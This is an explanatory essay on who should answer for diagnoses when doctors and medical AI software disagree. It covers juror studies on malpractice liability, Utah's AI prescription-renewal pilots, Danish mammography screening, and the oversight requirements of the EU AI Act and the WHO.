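### When the doctor sees nothing and the machine sees a spot

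The question of who answers for a decision becomes more pressing when the doctor and the software disagree. Suppose a doctor reads a woman's CT scan as normal, but the software reports an abnormality. The hospital could tell the doctor to defer to the software, let the doctor decide, or ask another doctor.

The table compares these rules using an invented example in which a hospital has 100 disagreements like this in a year and 10 of the patients have cancer. A second radiologist would spot 7 of those cancers and correctly clear 80 of the other 90 patients. The table assumes that a doctor left in charge never changes their mind.

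| Rule | Cancers followed up | Cancers missed | People without cancer who have more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to the machine | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Leave the doctor in charge | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ask another doctor | 7 | 3 | 10 |

If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, deferring to the machine and leaving the doctor in charge each cause 90 units of harm, while asking a second doctor causes 37. That advantage depends on the second doctor noticing what the first one missed. If both had the same training and overlooked the same faint shadows, the second reading would take time without changing the decision.

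Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, examine the arguments for all three rules. Grote and Berens discuss a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree with similar confidence. They think deferring to the algorithm can seem reasonable because it has probably learned from several experts. Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often exaggerate how accurate these systems are, and that a rule of deference undervalues what doctors learn from experience and from listening to the patient. Deferring also makes the doctor less answerable, because the doctor may be unable to reconstruct the reasons for the decision when the patient asks.

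Most official guidance favours letting doctors override the machine but rarely specifies when. Pozzi and colleagues point out that a doctor who simply distrusts algorithms could then overrule a reliable one. They found no well-documented medical example of this causing harm, so they cite a 2015 roller-coaster crash at Alton Towers in England, in which five people were seriously injured after staff overruled a computerised safety system. The crash shows that overrides can be dangerous, but it is not evidence of how often doctors' overrides cause harm.

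Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a second physician reviews the case when a machine's diagnosis contradicts the doctor's. Luxton (2022), in *AI decision-support*, calls this a third opinion, counting the machine's as the second, and notes that it keeps a physician in charge. Kempt and Nagel want another human because two doctors can explain their reasons to each other and share responsibility for the result, which neither can do with a machine. One patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* also thought that only another person could give a second opinion, and regarded a machine's advice as more data, like a blood test.

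Pozzi and colleagues reply that a third opinion takes time, which a patient with a dangerous clot may not have, and that the new doctor might propose something different again. The rule also requires no further review when the doctor and the software agree. If both miss a cancer, nobody takes another look, and the doctor may be more confident in the mistake because the software confirmed it.

### What the disagreement is about

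Pozzi and colleagues prefer to identify the kind of disagreement before choosing a response. Their main example is a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor, Parker, prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. Parker may have evidence the system lacks, having seen that the patient is stable and heard about past trouble with blood thinners. They may also weigh the same evidence differently, or put different values on avoiding a clot and avoiding a bleed. Parker could also settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither first recommended.

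The woman's scan could produce any of these disagreements. If her doctor knows that she once had pneumonia, an older scan might show that the spot is a scar. If the doctor and the software detect different things in the same image, another radiologist could help. But they might both detect the same tiny nodule, and the doctor might call it normal because such nodules are rarely cancer, while the software flags it because its threshold is low. Another reading would not resolve that disagreement, because the nodule's presence is not in dispute. Someone should ask the woman how much risk she is willing to accept.

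This approach seems right but incomplete. Pozzi and colleagues criticise guidance on overriding machines for not telling doctors what to do, but they also advise against any standard procedure. A doctor in an emergency department at night needs a default. The hospital could require a prompt human review when the disagreement is about what an image shows, and let the doctor act at once if waiting would be dangerous.

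None of these rules gives the patient much of a role. Pozzi and Jongsma ask in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* whether doctors should tell patients about disagreements with AI. Doctors should usually offer to, at least when the disagreement could change what happens next. If the doctor says only that the scan is normal, the woman won't know to ask for another one in three months. If the doctor tells her about the software's warning and she declines more tests, she has made the management decision herself, but the doctor still has to answer for how well the scan was read and explained.

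### Why physicians want the last word

Physicians' reasons for wanting final responsibility are more mixed than the arguments philosophers make for them. For *Many roads lead to Rome*, Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium about imaginary decision-support systems. The physicians thought aloud while sorting 30 statements about what such systems might do. Almost all wanted a physician to keep final responsibility, although most had little experience of decision support built into patient records.

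The researchers sorted the physicians' reasons into three groups. Some were psychological, in that the physician simply wanted to be in control. One respondent said, "I always want to do what I want." Others were about knowledge. Physicians wanted to understand what was going on and were more willing to follow advice that came with adequate information. The remaining reasons concerned professional autonomy, which these physicians thought a machine would disregard if it made the final choice.

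A doctor's wish for control gives a patient no reason to accept a less accurate diagnosis. The doctor's need to understand a recommendation is a better reason, because a doctor who doesn't understand it can't explain it to the patient or notice that it rests on a wrong fact. But doctors could have the information they need for this without making the final decision. Funer and Wiesing argue that professional autonomy is worth protecting only where it serves the patient. The physicians almost never mentioned patient autonomy or any other ethical principle.

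A surgeon's own experience can matter, however. A respondent pointed out that a machine might recommend the best-studied treatment when the patient would do better with the one the doctor knows best. If a surgeon has performed one operation 400 times and another only twice, that is a good reason to reject advice based on average results, though the hospital could also give the machine this information.

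Many of the physicians accepted limits on their authority. Several preferred a system that would let them overrule its advice only if they gave a reason. This would help a hospital that wants accountability, because patients could question a written reason and the hospital could later check whether the override was justified. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues also found that physicians cared more about feeling in charge than about how much control they had. A hospital could give them that feeling with an approval button that has no effect, but this would not make patients safer.

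### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with the machine

Courts could place liability on the doctor, the hospital or the software's maker. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, reports that traditional doctrine places it on clinicians, but that its division among clinicians, developers, manufacturers and hospitals is unsettled. In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care and injured her by breaching it. American juries usually decide whether the care was reasonable, while German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

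Experiments with mock jurors suggest that an AI's warning can count against a doctor who disagrees with it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. 2 Minute Medicine reports that participants were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had caught what the radiologist missed. If the AI had missed it too, they judged the radiologist no more favorably than if no AI had been used.

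Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. They learned its false discovery rate, the share of its alarms that are false, and its false omission rate, the share of scans it clears that are abnormal. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, the false discovery rate was 68 percent. A juror who knew that might understand why a doctor had dismissed an alarm. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview with AJMC (2026) that without these error rates, people may engage in "magical thinking about AI".

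The way the radiologist worked also affected the verdict. In a later experiment, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. As AJMC explains, the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleed and caused irreversible damage. Penn State reports that nearly 75 percent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's warning already available. That fell to 53 percent if the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the warning, even though the mistake and the injury were the same.

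Jurors also seem to judge doctors more favorably when their treatment decisions agree with a machine's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after chemotherapy. The doctor had given either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and an AI system had recommended one or the other. The table gives the average ratings from 1,202 American adults, where 7 means strong agreement that another careful doctor could have made the same decision.

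| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors were rated 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whichever dose that was. Tacconelli and colleagues instead emphasise that, when the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice earned similar ratings. They conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. The results largely match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). The 248 German physicians in the newer study also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice (5.31) lower than one who accepted it (6.03).

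These participants all read short descriptions rather than sitting through a trial with lawyers and expert witnesses. The chemotherapy study was also about treatment, not diagnosis, and used data collected in 2023 and 2024. Still, the findings count against the idea that having a stake makes a doctor a better independent judge. Doctors who expect jurors to punish them for disagreeing with the machine have a reason to follow it even when they think it is wrong.

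### Making the maker or the hospital liable

Placing more liability on hospitals and software makers would reduce that pressure. Both can also prevent errors more easily than a doctor can. A maker can improve the software, and a hospital can compare thousands of its readings with what later happened to the patients, whereas a doctor may never learn about a missed cancer.

*Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, which discusses Romanian practice, explains that a radiologist's civil liability normally depends on fault, while liability for defects in medical equipment does not. But a wrong answer from diagnostic software doesn't prove the software was defective. If a maker advertises that its software finds 90 percent of cancers, a patient whose cancer it misses may have been harmed by a product that worked as advertised. She would get nothing under a rule about defects unless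 a court thought 90 percent was too low. A hospital could cover such cases by agreeing to compensate patients whether or not anyone was at fault.

Liability could also distort makers' decisions. If a maker had to pay for missed cancers but not for unnecessary biopsies, it would have a financial reason to lower the software's threshold for flagging cancer, and many healthy people would have tests they might not have wanted. Requiring makers to compensate patients for serious harm from false alarms would reduce this incentive, as would letting hospitals and patients choose the threshold.

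### Who has to be able to answer

Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that a clinician can't transfer accountability to a tool incapable of moral judgement. That is true, but delegation can transfer accountability to other people. The managers who chose the software, set its limits and monitor its errors have more knowledge and control than a doctor who signs its reports but can't assess them.

Van Cauwenberge and colleagues describe Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's theory of "meaningful human control." The theory requires a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. It also requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and the moral significance of its effects. Having a human supervise each decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of control. A hospital could meet both requirements without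 a doctor approving every scan, and could fail them even if a doctor signed every report.

When an institution is responsible for a decision, no particular person may end up answering for it. After a missed cancer, the radiology department might refer the patient to the software's maker, who refers her to the committee that bought it. A hospital can prevent this by naming a person for each system who must investigate serious errors, meet the affected patients and suspend the software if necessary. That person would reason about the system and have a stake in how well it worked, but would not have reasoned about the patient's case before the result took effect.

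That difference matters little for reading a scan. The hospital can tell the patient what the software found, how often it misses cancers and why the hospital relied on it, and can have a radiologist examine the scan again. Management is different because the reasons for a decision may be specific to her. If a doctor advises against surgery because she wants to stay well enough to care for her husband, the software's average results can't justify that advice. Someone who discussed it with her has to be able to explain it, and this is where Parsons and Rodman's argument is strongest. The doctor can answer for the advice without having the authority to make her follow it.

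## Which diagnostic decisions can be delegated, and on what terms

A few systems make medical decisions without a doctor approving each one, or may soon do so. One screens people for diabetic eye disease, another adjusts insulin doses, and a third renews prescriptions in Utah. Only the first makes a diagnostic finding. The other two manage conditions that a clinician has already diagnosed, so they are weaker evidence about whether software can safely diagnose.

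### Screening eyes, adjusting insulin and renewing prescriptions

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina before a person notices any change in their sight. LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018, screens for this damage in primary-care clinics. A member of staff photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that they should be screened again in a year. No doctor has to read the photographs first. The software is meant only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with diabetic eye disease, and it gives no result if the photographs are too poor.

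The software's reported sensitivity is 87.2 percent and its specificity 90.7 percent. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease. The software would send 171 people to a specialist, who would find the disease in 87 of them and could reassure the other 84. It would clear 829 people, including 13 with the disease. Nothing would prompt those 13 to see a specialist before their next screen, which might miss the disease again for the same reason.

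Hindustan Times reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the target and the limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. The insulin trial described earlier tested the same kind of dosing but does not show how UpDoc performs in ordinary use. Dosing is easier to delegate than most medical tasks because the patient's next glucose readings usually show whether the dose was wrong.

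Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic is more ambitious on paper. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company followed a contract with safety and privacy protections. Patients answer clinical questions while the software reviews their prescription history. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injections. The software can't start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan. It refers uncertain cases to a physician, and pharmacists can refer any renewal, as Healthesystems notes.

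As of August 2026, Doctronic's prescription renewal software was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request. Early coverage had described it as renewing prescriptions without physicians, but "right now it's still humans in the loop," co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). Doctors would check 10 percent of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

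Accounts differ on when the first phase ends. Becker's Hospital Review reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, while Healthesystems says they review the first 250 patients. With 250 patients spread over 190 drugs, many drugs would have only one or two reviewed renewals.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. Of every 1,000 requests, the software recommended renewing about 720 and referred the other 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 65 or so. A second doctor reviewed those, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97 percent of renewals, which leaves about 22 that neither approved. If doctors had checked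 only one renewal in ten, about 19 of those 22 would have gone to the pharmacy unchecked.

These figures come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians. The 97 percent also includes renewals that one of the two doctors objected to, which makes the software look better. Utah has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, but no robust evidence yet that patients benefit.

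Doctors thought 31 percent of the software's referrals were unnecessary, and Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, says the company can tune it to approve more. That would change a decision threshold, so the earlier agreement rates would no longer describe the system. The legal scholar Michelle Mello warns of such "scope creep", in which a company changes a system after adoption with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

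The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports the board's view that every refill requires a new assessment, because patients may otherwise stay on an outdated drug for months or years. This argument is partly about diagnosis, since renewing an antidepressant assumes that the patient still has depression and that the original diagnosis was right. The state continued the pilot, but later changes included stricter requirements on health records and continuity of care, according to State of Utah slides.

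Utah's newer pilots, announced in October 2026, come closer to diagnosis. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one from Expect Fitness, whose software assigns diagnosis codes for pelvic-floor disorders from a questionnaire and drafts an exercise plan. Physical therapists review the plans at first. In another pilot, Nolla Health's app scores a patient's acne from a face scan and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will approve prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, review them weekly after they are issued for the next 400, and then spot-check at least 10 percent each month.

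Acne cream is a sensible place to start, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. But each of Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it, which is misleading. The prescription should state that software issued it and tell the patient how to reach the clinician.

### Conditions for taking the human out

Researchers in Singapore developed Spine AI, which measures the narrowing of the spinal canal on MRI scans. This narrowing, called lumbar spinal stenosis, can cause disabling back pain. A radiologist checks the software's measurements, but a proposal for automating the task would drop that check if three conditions held:

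1. The software is at least as good at the task as human experts.
2. An error would pose little risk to patients.
3. The gains in speed, accuracy and cost would do patients a lot of good.

The proposal applies only to a small part of the patient's care. One clinician sees the patient before the scan, and another decides afterwards whether to operate. Most patients never meet the radiologist, so they would lose little human contact. The software cuts a radiologist's reporting time from about ten minutes per scan to three, which would save about 7,800 hours a year across Singapore's 67,000 scans. Removing the radiologist would save roughly another 3,350.

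The argument that errors pose little risk works better for false alarms than for missed cases. A surgeon would probably notice that a patient with a false alarm did not need an operation. But if the software missed a patient's narrowing, the patient might never see a surgeon and could spend years in pain while doctors looked for another cause. A hospital would have to show that both kinds of error are low-risk before it dropped the check.

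In some places, requiring software to match experts is too strict. Patients in poorer countries can wait months for someone to read a scan, and some scans go unread. If a specialist would find 90 of 100 cases and the software only 80, the software would still find 80 more than a clinic with no specialist. A diagnosis would help those patients only if someone could then treat them, and many of these countries are short of surgeons.

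The three conditions also don't address whether anyone would discover the software's mistakes. A wrong insulin dose soon shows up in the patient's glucose readings, but a missed tumour may stay hidden for years. A hospital that delegates a diagnosis whose errors can stay hidden needs to follow up some of the patients the software cleared, or it won't know whether the first condition still holds.

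*Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence* (Jensen and Bjerring, 2026) examines the use of software in Danish breast-cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram without seeing each other's answer, and disagreements go to a consensus conference. The Capital Region of Denmark tested software that scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 and replaces the first radiologist when the score is 42 or lower. The second radiologist still reads the mammogram, but doesn't see the software's assessment and can't overrule it alone.

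Jensen and Bjerring compare this practice with a common view that medical AI should respect human autonomy, work under meaningful human oversight, and never have final authority. They argue that the Danish practice strains all three requirements yet is widely accepted, so the view can't be a universal standard. They explain the acceptance partly by a shortage of radiologists. But other parts of Danish health care are short of staff too, so they also point to women's fear while they wait for a result, since faster reading could shorten the wait.

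The Danish software can't clear a woman on its own. A human still reads every mammogram, and the software replaces a second radiologist only when it scores the risk as low. Its result in those cases is presumably always that nothing looks suspicious, so if the remaining radiologist disagrees, the case goes to other people. But the woman loses a second human reading, which matters if the remaining radiologist misses a cancer that another would have seen.

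Their evidence of acceptance is also limited. It comes mainly from policy documents and press reports, and a health authority can adopt a practice that patients would reject if they understood it. But automation bias is less of a danger with this design than it was in the MASAI trial, where radiologists had access to the software's marks. Here they can't see the software's answer, so they can't defer to it.

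### What the rules require

The World Health Organization's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) makes protecting human autonomy its first principle, and holds that people should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. It allows the amount of oversight to vary with the risk, as long as the oversight is meaningful, so a doctor does not have to approve every diagnosis. Its examples of oversight include deciding whether to use AI for a particular decision at all and making sure that a clinician can override the result. Governments are not required to follow the guidance.

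Once binding, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. How much oversight the Act requires depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

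This is also a duty of supervision. Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for certain biometric identification systems, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. It has no similar rule for diagnosis, though lawmakers could have written one.

The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed these duties to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to December 2027 for other high-risk AI. The original date for medical devices was August 2027. In the meantime, hospitals and manufacturers must still follow the EU's existing law on medical devices.

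The FDA's position is less settled. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper in which, Owens reports, it considered assessing devices based on generative AI much as physicians are evaluated. A discussion paper creates no duties, so it requires neither approval nor supervision. The comparison with physicians would favour supervision, since a qualified doctor doesn't need a colleague to approve each diagnosis. But the comparison has a weakness, because an examiner can assume that a doctor who handles hard cases will also manage easy ones, while software that passes the same examination might still fail on something simple.

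The AMA also published a framework in August 2026, written with the Digital Medicine Society. It lists physicians' enduring responsibilities as human connection, clinical judgement and responsible stewardship of technology, none of which amounts to approving every output. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, went further when he told Owens that physicians "have to be in the loop", but he did not specify which decisions. In its October framework, the AMA also accepts oversight by an institution. Overall, the AMA insists on a central role for physicians without clearly requiring their approval in each case.

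Older laws can be stricter than any of these texts. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene. A hospital that wants to delegate a decision therefore has to check the rules on who may practise medicine as well as the rules on AI.

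### Being told, refusing and contesting

If no doctor has to approve a diagnosis, patients could have rights against the software. In 2020, the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defended one such right, the right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. The weak version lets patients refuse a diagnosis made by software alone, while the strong version extends this to any diagnosis that involves software.

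Ploug and Holm base the right partly on people's concerns about where medical AI is taking society. For example, a patient might not want to help a few companies gain control of diagnosis. Hatherley (2024) replies in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that this reasoning would justify far too much. Patients in the United States have had reasonable concerns about managed care for decades, but nobody thinks that each of them has a right to be treated outside it. The strong version would also become impractical as manufacturers build AI into X-ray and MRI machines, because hospitals would have to keep a second set of equipment without it.

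These are good objections to the strong version, but they barely weaken the weak one, which a hospital can usually satisfy by having a person read the same image. European law already contains something similar in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where it permits such decisions under a contract or with explicit consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. It is debatable whether a routine screening result affects someone significantly enough for the article to apply.

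Patients can't refuse software they don't know about, which is one reason to think doctors must disclose it. Hatherley rejects that duty. He borrows a comparison from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, who notes that doctors also rely on journal articles and vague memories of lectures without listing these for their patients. Hatherley argues that if software is too unreliable to use safely, the hospital should fix it or stop using it, because telling the patient would not make it safer and might give the hospital an excuse when something went wrong.

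Hatherley limits his argument to software that supports a clinician's decision, and his reasons depend on that limit. A doctor who consults a textbook still makes the diagnosis, but no doctor makes one when an eye-screening system sends a patient home. A patient who believes a doctor examined the photographs is then mistaken. Hospitals should therefore tell patients when they delegate a diagnosis to software, even if Hatherley is right about decision support. His warning against using disclosure as an excuse still applies, because a patient who has been told about the software has not agreed to accept its avoidable mistakes.

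Ploug and Holm also think patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis. To do so effectively, patients would need to know what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how it and the staff divided the work. A man with darker skin could then ask whether a system for spotting skin cancer had been tested on people like him. In later work, Ploug and Holm defend a right to a second opinion, which they think an independent AI system could sometimes provide.

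For a serious finding, the second opinion should come from a person. A second AI system would be quick and cheap, and might catch an error that only the first makes, but two systems trained on similar images could make the same mistake. A person can also act on the patient's objections.

All these rights protect patients better from false alarms than from missed disease. Of the 1,000 people in the eye-screening example, the 84 with false alarms would see a specialist anyway. The software would clear the 13 with missed disease, who would then have no reason to contest the result. Patients' rights therefore can't replace the hospital's own checks on the people the software clears.

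### Refusing the machine when there is no doctor

A right to refuse AI diagnosis does little for a patient who has no other way to get a diagnosis. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month in Utah, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. A patient who can't afford the dermatologist can refuse the app only by leaving their acne untreated. That may be tolerable for acne, but a patient who refuses in the same position with a suspected cancer could die.

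Utah's officials see AI mainly as a way to widen access. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, told FOX 13 that it could lower costs and make better use of scarce health workers (*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Rajiva Gupta, a physician in Gurgaon, warns in Hindustan Times that India must avoid AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. Both views are reasonable. Banning the software would not give anyone a doctor, but its low price could make it easier for a government to stop trying to provide doctors.

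Delegating diagnosis to software can make patients' right to refuse it easier to honour if the time saved goes to those who want a human. Suppose a district has 1,000 people to screen for diabetic eye disease and one specialist who can see 300 of them. Without software, 700 go unscreened. If software screens everyone and flags 171, the specialist can see those people and has 129 appointments left. About 155 people could refuse the software and still see the specialist, because each refusal also reduces the number the software is likely to flag. If 400 refused, there would be a queue that included some people with serious disease.

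A hospital that promises patients a right to refuse AI diagnosis should therefore offer diagnosis by a human at no extra charge and within a medically safe time, and publish how long patients wait for it. If it can't, it may still be right to offer the software, but it shouldn't treat a patient's acceptance as evidence that they prefer a machine, or as a reason to stop recruiting doctors.

### An eye screen, a suspected cancer and a psychiatric diagnosis

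Whether these terms allow a decision to be delegated depends on the diagnosis. The table applies them to three cases, assuming that the hospital has tested the software on its own patients.

| Case | What software could do without approval | What should wait for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Routine eye screen | Issue the result and refer patients who need a specialist | Diagnosis and treatment after a referral |
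| Suspected lung cancer | Flag an X-ray and request a CT scan | Closing the case, and any irreversible treatment |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | Ask standard questions and report a score | The diagnosis itself |

The eye screen is the best candidate for delegation. The task is narrow, a specialist corrects the false alarms, and patients whose disease the software misses can be screened again a year later. The clinic should tell patients that software reads the photographs, offer a human reading, and have specialists re-examine a sample of the patients the software cleared. The clinic should also explain that a clear result covers only diabetic eye disease, since someone could pass the screen and still have glaucoma.

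For the woman with the seven-week cough, a missed cancer would be much worse than an unnecessary scan. If the software in the earlier example requested CT scans for all 140 people whose X-rays it flagged, 95 of them would be offered a scan they didn't need, which they could decline. If it also closed the other 860 cases, five people with cancer would be wrongly reassured. The hospital could let the software start an investigation but allow only a clinician who has heard the patient's history to end one. It could relax that rule if follow-up showed that software given the same history missed no more cancers than clinicians did.

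Cancer treatment calls for more caution than a scan. Bisson and colleagues want hospitals to define in advance when a human must step in, such as for high-risk interventions and irreversible outcomes. Removing part of a lung is high-risk and irreversible, so a person should review the evidence for cancer before the operation, even if the software has read thousands of biopsies correctly, and the patient has to consent in any case.

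A psychiatric diagnosis fails most of the conditions for delegation. No biopsy can settle whether someone has bipolar disorder, so researchers can usually measure the software's accuracy only against the judgement of clinicians, who may disagree. The diagnosis depends heavily on what the patient says and on how much distress or disruption counts as illness. Errors are also risky, because a psychiatric label, like one of drug misuse, can damage the patient's credibility and sometimes contributes to a decision to detain them. A clinician who has talked to the patient should therefore make the diagnosis, and a patient who disputes it should be able to have someone else review it.

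Faster help could still greatly benefit a person who faces a six-month wait for a psychiatrist. Software could interview them that evening, report that their answers suggest severe depression, and connect them at once to a crisis service if they mention suicide. The clinic should record the finding as a screening result so that later readers of the file don't mistake it for a diagnosis.
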